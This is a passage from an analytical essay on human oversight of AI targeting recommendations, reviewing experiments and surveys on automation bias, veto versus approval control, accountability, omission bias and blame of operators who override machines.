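None of these experiments reproduced the short veto that Sharkey objects to. Haduong and Smith's participants lost a bonus when they ran out of time, and the Belgian officers moved on to the next scenario. The luggage experiment was the only one in which running out of time counted as a decision. Rieger and colleagues told participants that a late answer would count as "no threat", so a bag got through if they didn't finish searching it in time.

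The hurried screeners missed more weapons than the group that had 10 seconds. Their accuracy was 9.4 points lower on bags with a weapon but only 4 points lower on bags without one. Some of the extra misses may have happened because they had not finished searching. One hurried participant never pressed the "no threat" key in time for any bag without a weapon.

If the operator has only a veto, the system attacks when the operator runs out of time to check a target. Suppose a system wrongly marks 100 friendly aircraft as hostile. The operator finishes checking 80 of them in time and wrongly accepts the label for 40% of those, or 32. If the system needs approval, it fires at those 32. If the operator has only a veto, it also fires at the 20 whose checks were unfinished, for a total of 52.

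| Friendly aircraft checked in time | Fired at with approval | Fired at with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| **80 of 100** | 32 | 52 |
| **50 of 100** | 20 | 70 |

In both rows, the operator accepts 40% of the wrong labels they have time to check. Shortening the window still raises the number of wrongful attacks under a veto and lowers it under approval. So a short veto window can be dangerous even if Rieger and colleagues are right that haste need not increase dependence. Laboratory figures for how often people accept wrong advice would understate the problem, because they leave out the cases a veto would decide by default.

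The comparison reverses when all 100 tracks are real missiles. If the operator again finishes 80 checks and correctly accepts 95% of those labels, interceptors are launched at 76 missiles under approval and at 96 under a veto, because the 20 unchecked launches go ahead. This is the reason to prefer a veto for a ship under attack in water with no civilian traffic, but it does not apply when most of the tracks are airliners.

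With a veto, the operator also tends to get the advice first, since the window usually opens when the machine announces its choice. Swaroop's players became most deferential under pressure when the advice came first. An operator who had been following the track for several minutes would be better placed, because they could compare the machine's label with their own earlier judgement. The findings of Cao and colleagues suggest that this operator might well keep to that judgement when the window is short, which would help if it was right and the machine was wrong. An operator who first looks at the track when the alarm sounds has only a few seconds in which to form a judgement and object to the machine's.

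## Experiments with simulated weapons decisions

The experiments on time pressure mostly used tasks involving luggage, medicines and hotel reviews, and the one with military officers could not show how far they deferred to the AI. Four other studies gave people a simulated weapons task and a machine whose advice was sometimes wrong. The oldest is Cummings's study of Tomahawk missiles, the only weapons experiment that Sharkey cites. The others are a pair of simulated drone missions with a robot adviser, an aircraft identification test in nine countries, and the same test at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

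### Choosing a Tomahawk on paper

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. It expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air defence launcher that had just begun transmitting, a controller would have a few minutes to choose which missile to redirect. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment on whether software should recommend a missile to the controller.

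The participants were 64 University of Virginia students taking a course on human-machine interfaces. After about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz, each student solved two problems on paper. A printed table listed the missiles, their existing targets and the minutes left to redirect each one, and the student circled the missile that should go to the new target. For one problem, the table also had a shaded circle beside each of the three candidate missiles, with darker shading for missiles the computer rated higher.

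Half of the students saw a correct rating. The other half had intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong. Cummings and Guerlain give the example of a forecast that another target will soon appear. A controller who knew this might want to hold back the missile that the computer rated best.

Students decided faster with the ratings, whether the ratings were right or wrong, but were not significantly more or less accurate overall (p = 0.222). Students with a wrong rating chose the right missile less often than students with a correct one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart, without percentages.

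This is weak evidence of automation bias. The students with a wrong rating also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. The paper does not compare them with students who saw the same intelligence but no rating, which would have been a better comparison. The researchers also compared the two groups with McNemar's test, although it is meant for pairs of answers from the same people. They called their results ambiguous and took a cautious approach to the next prototype, whose software would find the missiles that could reach the target and leave the choice to the controller.

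Sharkey describes the result as a significant loss of accuracy among "operators using Level 3 control" when the computer was wrong. Accuracy did fall, but the participants were students, and they were not using Level 3 control, in which a person approves or rejects a single target. They chose among three ranked missiles for a target that somebody else had already selected. Cummings and Guerlain report that they compared steps 1 and 2 of a ten-step scale of automation, on which approval is step 5 and a limited time to veto is step 6.

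Sharkey's footnote also points to a different article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), which discusses how a computer interface can weaken its user's sense of responsibility and mentions the 2004 paper only in passing. The experiment fits Sharkey's warning about ranked lists better than his rejection of approval, and nobody in it had to judge whether a target was legitimate. The Berlin experiment with wrong diagnoses is better evidence for his claim about approval, although it did not involve weapons.

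### Drone strikes with a random adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to command a simulated drone with help from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs flashed for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

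The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants could think for as long as they liked, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been correct. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that participants could not treat never firing as the safe choice.

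| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer was right** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed their answer when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **Final answer was right when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance. Their loss of accuracy over the whole mission was about half as large as in those cases, because they almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

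The robot's appearance made little difference. The students deferred as often to a robot projected on a screen as to one standing in the room. Online participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. A label on a targeting screen might therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

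Participants deferred selectively. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and those who changed their answers had been less confident (about 50 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept them (about 66). Participants were also less willing to reclassify civilians as enemies than enemies as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to mislead into attacking than into holding back. Skitka's studies of imagined emergencies suggested instead a preference for acting, but none of them involved killing anyone.

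Whether this was "overtrust" depends on what the participants could have known. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process such images, and the online participants rated it as better at the task than they were. Suppose a person is 55% sure of an answer and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. If the robot disagrees, and the two err independently, there is a 77% chance the robot is right, so the person should change the answer.

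The frequent disagreements were only weak evidence that something was wrong. A person who was right 70% of the time would disagree even with a robot that was right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12, and these participants disagreed with theirs in six. The experiments show that people readily trust an adviser of unknown quality when they are unsure of themselves, but not that people disregard evidence against the adviser, because the participants had no such evidence except their own memory.

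### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults the simpler task of deciding from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The participants lived in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States.

Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and then five harder, and had 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. After answering, most received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some of the advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing and training. The advice was right half of the time under both descriptions.

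Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to rise and then fall as they learned more about it. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it, someone who knows a little may overrate it, and an expert should know when to check it. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. To test this, they scored each person's familiarity with AI (e.g. from the news or from work), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications), then combined the three scores into an index of AI background. They estimated how likely people at each level of the index were to change their answer after advice from the AI.

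| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Combined background** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence for the downward part of the curve for combined background is weaker than the evidence for the upward part. In the statistical model, a background score of B adds 1.289B − 1.547B² to the log-odds of changing an answer. This expression peaks at B = 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The published figure of 16% is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest actual score, 0.86, the same formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The simple averages do peak nearer the middle of the range, so the general shape may be right. But few participants knew enough about AI to show what experts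 would do, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The curve shows how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI, whether that advice was right or wrong, so it also does not measure mistakes. People at the peak may have corrected more errors as well as made more. Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence of good judgement in an appendix, where they take the people who had done poorly when practising the task and count only changes from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

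Many participants had little reason to trust their own judgement. Even without a time limit, they correctly identified only 53% of the practice aircraft on average, barely better than guessing. Those who got none right changed more than 25% of their test answers after AI advice, while those who got all five right changed 18%. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. This increase is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds always came last and also hid more of the aircraft.

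### West Point cadets and young civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

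| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Changed to the AI's wrong answer** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Did not change to the AI's right answer** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| **Changed to the AI's wrong answer, adjusted, wrong advice only** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that covers only 870 rounds with wrong advice and controls for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The AI was wrong about half of the time, so excluding the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rates, while the controls change them little. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

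Even the higher rates leave out some wrong answers that would matter in an attack, because Kahn and colleagues count automation bias only when a participant gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. If a cadet and the AI both mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the error is not counted, although the aircraft would be just as likely to be shot down. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the test, they started with the wrong answer in 23% of the rounds with wrong advice and gave up the right one in another 8%, so they ended up wrong in about three in ten of those rounds.

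The cadets were clearly harder to mislead, but the reason is uncertain. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing, so some may not have understood the task or tried to do it well. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of effort. The cadets were also more likely to be men (72%, compared with 43%) and to be studying science or engineering. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

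Timing is another possible explanation, because the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. This is a fair argument about the identification task, but it is less convincing about AI advice, because three years of seeing AI make plausible mistakes could teach anyone to question its advice. A new survey of civilians alongside the cadets would have settled the question.

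Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI may have helped. Their own model does not support the suggestion about AI lessons, because people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the model separated cadets from civilians. However, the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

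### How much algorithm aversion there was

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, failing to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is misleading because it includes every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer, even if the participant had already given that answer. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly without the AI's help would score about 50% for aversion and 0% for bias.

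A participant can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. If everyone had guessed, this would have happened in about a quarter of the rounds, so at least 20 of the 45 percentage points must come from people who agreed with the AI from the start. For cadets who were right 77% of the time, actual rejections could account for at most about 12 points. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their finding that cadets and civilians were equally averse is also unreliable, because the two groups probably differed in how often they needed the advice.

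The comparison between AI and human advisers is a cleaner test, since both gave equally good advice. In the nine-country survey, people followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, which is a modest sign of aversion to machines, but they followed an AI still in training more often than a human still in training. The cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI (6.5%) and the human (6.1%). These results suggest that aversion to machines was weak in these tasks, and that much of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

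The cadets responded more to the description of the adviser. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In a real unit it would be, because a tested system should be better than an untested one. In the experiment, however, the adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions. An officer who relies on a system's test record could be misled in the same way if the enemy has changed tactics since the tests.

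Holbrook's participants kept their answers in a third or more of the disagreements, but this was not aversion either, because the robot's advice was random and they had no reason to follow it. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would use a system more accurate than the participants, tell them how accurate it was, and count only the rounds in which it corrected them.

### Why people deferred more to the robot

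Holbrook's participants seem to have been very deferential to advice and the cadets mostly averse to it, but the studies' rates were calculated differently. Holbrook's rates are based only on cases where the adviser and participant disagreed, while the aircraft rates are the share of all advised answers that people changed. The advice in the aircraft test was right half the time, so it must have contradicted people in about half of the rounds, however skilled they were. Doubling the aircraft rates therefore puts them on roughly the same scale as Holbrook's.

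| Participants | Task | Changed their answer when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults online** | Drone | 67% |
| **Students** | Drone | 58% |
| **Adults in nine countries** | Aircraft | Up to 46% |
| **Young civilians** | Aircraft | Up to 46% |
| **Cadets** | Aircraft | Up to 28% |

The aircraft figures are upper limits because some people may have changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed. They may also be too high because Kahn and colleagues report lower overall rates in their text (11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets) than in their summary tables (23% and 14%), without explaining the difference. With either set of figures, people deferred less in the aircraft test than in the drone task.

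The most plausible explanation is that participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. In the drone task, the decisive symbol had been on the screen for only two thirds of a second and had disappeared before the robot spoke, so participants could check the advice only against their memory.

Holbrook's participants had as much time as they wanted and still deferred more than people who had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, so time cannot explain the difference. This agrees with the prediction from psychological theory that extra time helps only supervisors who have evidence other than the recommendation. It also suggests that Sharkey was right to doubt human approval even when there is no short deadline, at least when the person approving has no other evidence to check.

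Memory load probably contributed too. Participants had to remember which symbol went with which of eight photographs, and deliberation relies on the same limited working memory. Removing the symbol both added this load and left participants with nothing to check, so Holbrook's design cannot separate the two effects. Letting half of the participants call the marked photographs back to the screen would test how much the chance to check matters.

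Difficulty alone looks less important, because both groups in Holbrook's drone task gave more right answers at first than the average participant in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft practice, yet they deferred more. Participants' sense of difficulty may matter more than their actual performance. Holbrook's participants felt unsure and had no feedback to reassure them, while Horowitz and Kahn's had seen their practice results.

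The kind of participant also matters, since cadets and civilians behaved differently on the same test. But the use of students does not by itself explain Holbrook's result, because the online sample had an average age of 42 and deferred even more. Nobody has given cadets the drone task. If they deferred to the robot as often as the students did, we could infer little from their good results with aircraft about officers who review targets with little evidence. If they kept to their own judgments, training or selection would seem more important than the task.

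All of these participants except the Tomahawk students gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and answering first gave people some protection in Swaroop's experiment. Targeting software often shows its proposal first, so the rates from the drone and aircraft studies may be lower than the rates among people who use such software.

### What simulations leave out

None of the four studies could detect omission errors. The Tomahawk students always had a target, and the robot commented on every photograph. In the aircraft test, some rounds had no adviser, but participants had no second chance to answer in those rounds. An experiment on omission would have to include threats that the machine failed to mention, such as a rocket launcher left off a program's list, and count how many people found them. Researchers could simulate such omissions, as they have done with cockpit gauges, but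 other features of war are harder or impossible to reproduce.

Ethical experiments cannot put lives at stake. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, and their reluctance to reclassify civilians as enemies supports this, but they knew the missiles were not real. A crew that expects to die if it wrongly holds fire may weigh the same advice very differently.

The experimenters also decided in advance which aircraft were friendly and which buildings held civilians, whereas in a war no one may ever establish whether someone who was killed was a fighter. No participant had to judge whether an attack on a real fighter would do excessive harm to the people nearby.

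A session of 10 or 12 rounds cannot reproduce months of duty with a system that is nearly always right. The cadets' adviser was wrong half of the time, and laboratory studies of monitoring give reasons to expect less careful checking when failures are rare. Officers working with a more reliable system might therefore accept a larger share of its wrong proposals than the 8.3% of wrong advice that the cadets accepted. If a targeting program made 10 wrong proposals in every 1,000, officers would accept fewer than one of them on average at the cadets' rate, and more if they checked less carefully.

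The participants also decided alone, without orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures could require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such procedures might approve many wrong targets without any personal bias towards the machine, and a test of individual judgement would not reveal the problem.

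## Experiments and surveys on blame and the fear of error

The participants in the simulated weapons tasks did not have to explain their mistakes to anyone. A real supervisor may have to answer to a commander, a board of inquiry or a court, and knows this while deciding. Fear of error could therefore change decisions even when the supervisor has enough time and evidence.

Very little of the research on this subject involves weapons operators. Researchers have tested accountability mainly on students and airline pilots, and have studied blame by asking the public to judge doctors and drivers. Military officers and cadets have answered surveys about trusting AI, but those surveys recorded their attitudes rather than their decisions. The other findings can be applied to weapons only by inference from medicine and aviation.

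### Three fears and a payoff table

A supervisor may fear missing a real attack, killing the wrong people, or being blamed for overriding a machine that turns out to be right. Fear of missing an attack favours firing, whatever the machine recommends. It can lead a crew to accept a wrong "hostile" label or disregard a correct "friendly" one. Fear of attack may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner that the ship's computer had identified correctly. Fear of killing the wrong people favours holding fire, while fear of blame favours following the machine's recommendation, whichever it is.

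The strength of each push depends on which mistakes superiors punish. The earlier calculation for a disputed vehicle also works if the operator's own penalties replace the harm done. Let W be the penalty an operator expects for a wrongful killing and M the penalty for a missed attack, with no penalty for a correct decision. Firing is the safer choice for the operator's career when p, the probability of a real threat, is greater than W/(W + M). The penalties below are invented.

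| What superiors punish most | W | M | Operator fires if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both mistakes equally** | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| **Missed attacks** | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| **Wrongful killings** | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| **Overriding, when the machine says "hostile"** | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| **Overriding, when the machine says "friendly"** | 10 | 2 | 83% |

In the last two rows, superiors largely excuse a mistake if the operator followed the machine, so the operator needs little evidence to agree with it and a great deal to disagree.

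An operator in this position can accept wrong advice without trusting the machine too much or neglecting the evidence. An operator who weighed the harm of each mistake would have held fire at an 83% chance that the disputed vehicle was hostile, but one who expected punishment mainly for overriding the machine would have fired, despite judging the odds correctly. More time would help little, since the second operator would hold fire only if new evidence brought the probability below 17%.

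People do respond to consequences of this kind, at least in imagined situations. In Skitka's study of an overheating car, students leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but showed no preference in a dangerous one, where stopping carried its own risk. However, the students were weighing physical danger, and people may respond differently to blame.

### Making people answer for their decisions

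*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether students using an automated aid would make fewer errors if they had to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not have the same effect.

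This finding raises a concern about a targeting cell whose commander counts how many names it clears each day. Its officers are accountable for speed, which gives them no additional reason to look for the program's mistakes.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment closer to a weapons task, in which 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the poorer aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability may have made students check the poorer aid more carefully, or it may have made students with the better aid do worse, for instance by leading them to doubt good advice.

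Professional pilots did not respond to imposed accountability in the same way. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots' performance in simulated flights with an automated cockpit. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it does not show that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel responsible. An experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight may have added little because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives every working day. Weapons crews probably resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect.

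Accountability can also make people conform. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose preferred answer they don't know. The audience also needs to care about accuracy and about how people reach a decision, not just about the result. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to adopt that view. For example, a reviewer whose commander has praised the targeting program knows that agreeing with the program will be easier to defend.

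### Harm by doing nothing

People often judge harm more leniently when it results from inaction. Psychologists call this omission bias, where "omission" means not acting, unlike in "omission error", where it means missing a fault. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) described a tennis player who wants a rival to eat a dish that will make the rival ill. The player either recommends the dish or keeps quiet while the rival orders it. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, although the player's intention and the result were the same.

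The same preference can affect decisions about risk. In a study by Ritov and Baron (1990), people considered whether to vaccinate a child against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. Many refused a vaccine that would itself kill fewer than 10 in 10,000, because they did not want to cause a death by acting.

For a weapons supervisor, what counts as inaction depends on the controls.

| | Wrongful killing | Missed attack |
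|---|---|---|
| **System needs approval** | The operator acts (approves) | The operator does nothing |
| **Operator has only a veto** | The operator does nothing | The operator acts (stops the launch) |

If the system needs approval to fire, omission bias should make an operator more reluctant to give it. If the system fires unless the operator vetoes it, the same bias should make the operator more reluctant to intervene, because the veto is the only action available and any deaths that follow from it will seem to be the operator's doing. A veto may therefore discourage intervention even when there is enough time to intervene, which would strengthen Sharkey's objection to vetoes.

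An inquiry might instead treat switching on the automatic mode as the decisive act, or regard a failure to veto as a breach of duty, since stopping bad attacks is the supervisor's job. Haidt and Baron (1996) reported that people distinguish less between acts and omissions when someone's role carries a special responsibility. But a watch officer's most obvious responsibility is to the ship's own crew. That duty could remove the excuse of having only failed to act when a missile gets through, but leave more of that excuse when the machine fires at strangers.

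The actions open to Skitka's students were only precautions, so their preference for action may not contradict omission bias. Firing a missile is a precaution for the ship but may also kill people, so the two findings predict different behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by comparing approval with a veto in the same simulated attack and asking observers to assign blame afterwards.

### How observers judge doctors who disagree with AI

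Researchers have studied blame for following or rejecting AI mainly in medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had about 2,000 American adults act as jurors. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

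In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries consist of laypeople. The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

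| Dose | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **Standard** | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| **Unusual** | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| **Unusual** | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently by mistake.)

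In the 2020 results, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants therefore judged a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against it. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants were harder on doctors who rejected correct advice than on those who followed wrong advice. Being judged this way would make a supervisor afraid to override the system.

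By 2023, however, the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points among American participants, about a third of the earlier figure. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the overall pattern held, but a fall of this size matters to anyone estimating how much blame an operator risks. Attitudes to AI may have changed as people became familiar with chatbots. The two teams also recruited through different companies, and both excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, so the samples may not be comparable.

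In weapons decisions, the nearest equivalent of standard care is the unit's procedure or its rules of engagement. A crew that holds fire against the computer's advice is most open to blame if the procedure also called for firing. If the rules said to hold fire when in doubt, the crew would be more like the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. A clear rule about doubt might protect an operator who overrides the computer, provided the inquiry gives the rule as much weight as the computer's advice.

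Studies of radiologists have produced similar results. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in a chest scan. One group heard nothing about AI, and four others were told different things about an AI system. Jurors judged the radiologist more leniently if the AI had also missed the problem than if it had found it. They were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. An inquiry might likewise blame an operator more if it hears only that the computer classified a target as hostile than if it also hears how often the computer was wrong.

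The same researchers then tested whether the order of judgement and advice affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a case in which an AI correctly flagged a bleed on a scan but the radiologist saw none. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% found a breach of duty. When the radiologist had also read it before the warning, 53% still did. In Swaroop's experiment, judging before seeing the advice made people somewhat less likely to defer to AI, and here it also made jurors less likely to blame the radiologist.

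Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such judgements encourage radiologists to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients may then undergo unnecessary tests. That harm is fairly mild, but a supervisor who agrees with a targeting program to avoid blame may authorise a killing.

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some doctors were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's. One also expected blame for agreeing, saying that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

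These experiments show which decision is likely to draw more blame in a malpractice case, but military inquiries differ in ways that could change the result. The investigators are professionals, often from the organisation that bought the system, and much of the evidence may be secret. A doctor who wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects advice harms the same patient, whereas an operator who wrongly overrides the system may lose comrades and one who wrongly agrees with it may kill foreigners. If investigators give more weight to the deaths of comrades, the penalty for overriding would be greater than the medical studies suggest.

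### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator instead protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, although a control panel light had misled them. It showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve was still open. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish does not deny that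 the crew made mistakes, but objects to explanations that leave out how automation had shaped the crew's skills and the situation they suddenly had to handle.

Case studies cannot show how common this is, because a researcher looking for scapegoats will choose accidents that produced them. Awad and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea by asking people to assign blame when a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. This supports Elish's argument in the case that matters most to supervision, when the machine makes a mistake and the person fails to correct it.

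Cummings describes an opposite danger, that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" between its users and the consequences of their decisions, especially if they see the computer as a legitimate authority. Both accounts can be true of the same operator, who may feel little responsibility when approving a decision but later receive most of the blame for it.

Elish's argument implies that an operator faces penalties for both mistakes in the payoff table. If both W and M double, W/(W + M) stays the same, so general fear of blame need not favour either firing or holding fire. It could still harm the decision by occupying working memory. Fear of blame leads an operator to defer to the machine only if the operator expects a smaller penalty for a mistake made with the machine than for one made against it. The medical experiments suggest that this expectation is often reasonable.

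### What officers and cadets say about trusting AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of each scenario to estimate the influence of each feature. Officers imagined that the US Army was using a new AI technology in a large war, and each rated their trust in the technology in nine scenarios. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and the number of soldiers it saved. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of what appears to be the same survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 observations, and does not treat the officers as representative of the armed forces.

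On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, in scenarios with the most civilian deaths. It fell less, to 0.58, when the systems saved very few soldiers. These officers seem to have cared about avoiding civilian deaths at least as much as about protecting their own side, although they were rating technologies rather than responding to an attack.

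Some answers also concerned blame. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Officers trusted military AI more under international regulation than under none. Those who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it somewhat more, though the evidence for this second result is weak (p < 0.10). Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame after an accident. That is plausible, but officers might also see approval as a sign that somebody had tested the system properly. A scenario that varied who would face punishment could have distinguished between these explanations.

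*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the results in a podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, and considered "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers. Lushenko said that cadets could learn to trust this arrangement about as much as they already trusted AI in strategic decisions, whereas senior officers had learned to support technologies they did not trust because military leaders regarded those technologies as decisive.

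An officer who distrusts a system may still follow its advice. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their computer but still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. Conversely, someone who trusts a system in general may check it carefully when lives are at stake. Lushenko presents the war-college results as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, but the survey measured only what officers said about trust.

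The West Point cadets who identified aircraft provide some evidence of how military personnel behave, but nobody threatened them with punishment for a wrong answer. A more useful experiment would give serving air defence crews and targeting officers a simulated task in which the machine is sometimes wrong. Before starting, one group would be told that a board will review only missed attacks, a second that it will review only wrongful killings, and a third that it will review every decision to override the machine. If fear of blame makes people defer to the machine, the third group should accept more of its wrong recommendations than the other two, both to fire and to hold fire, even with plenty of time to check.

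## Accident investigations in air and missile defence

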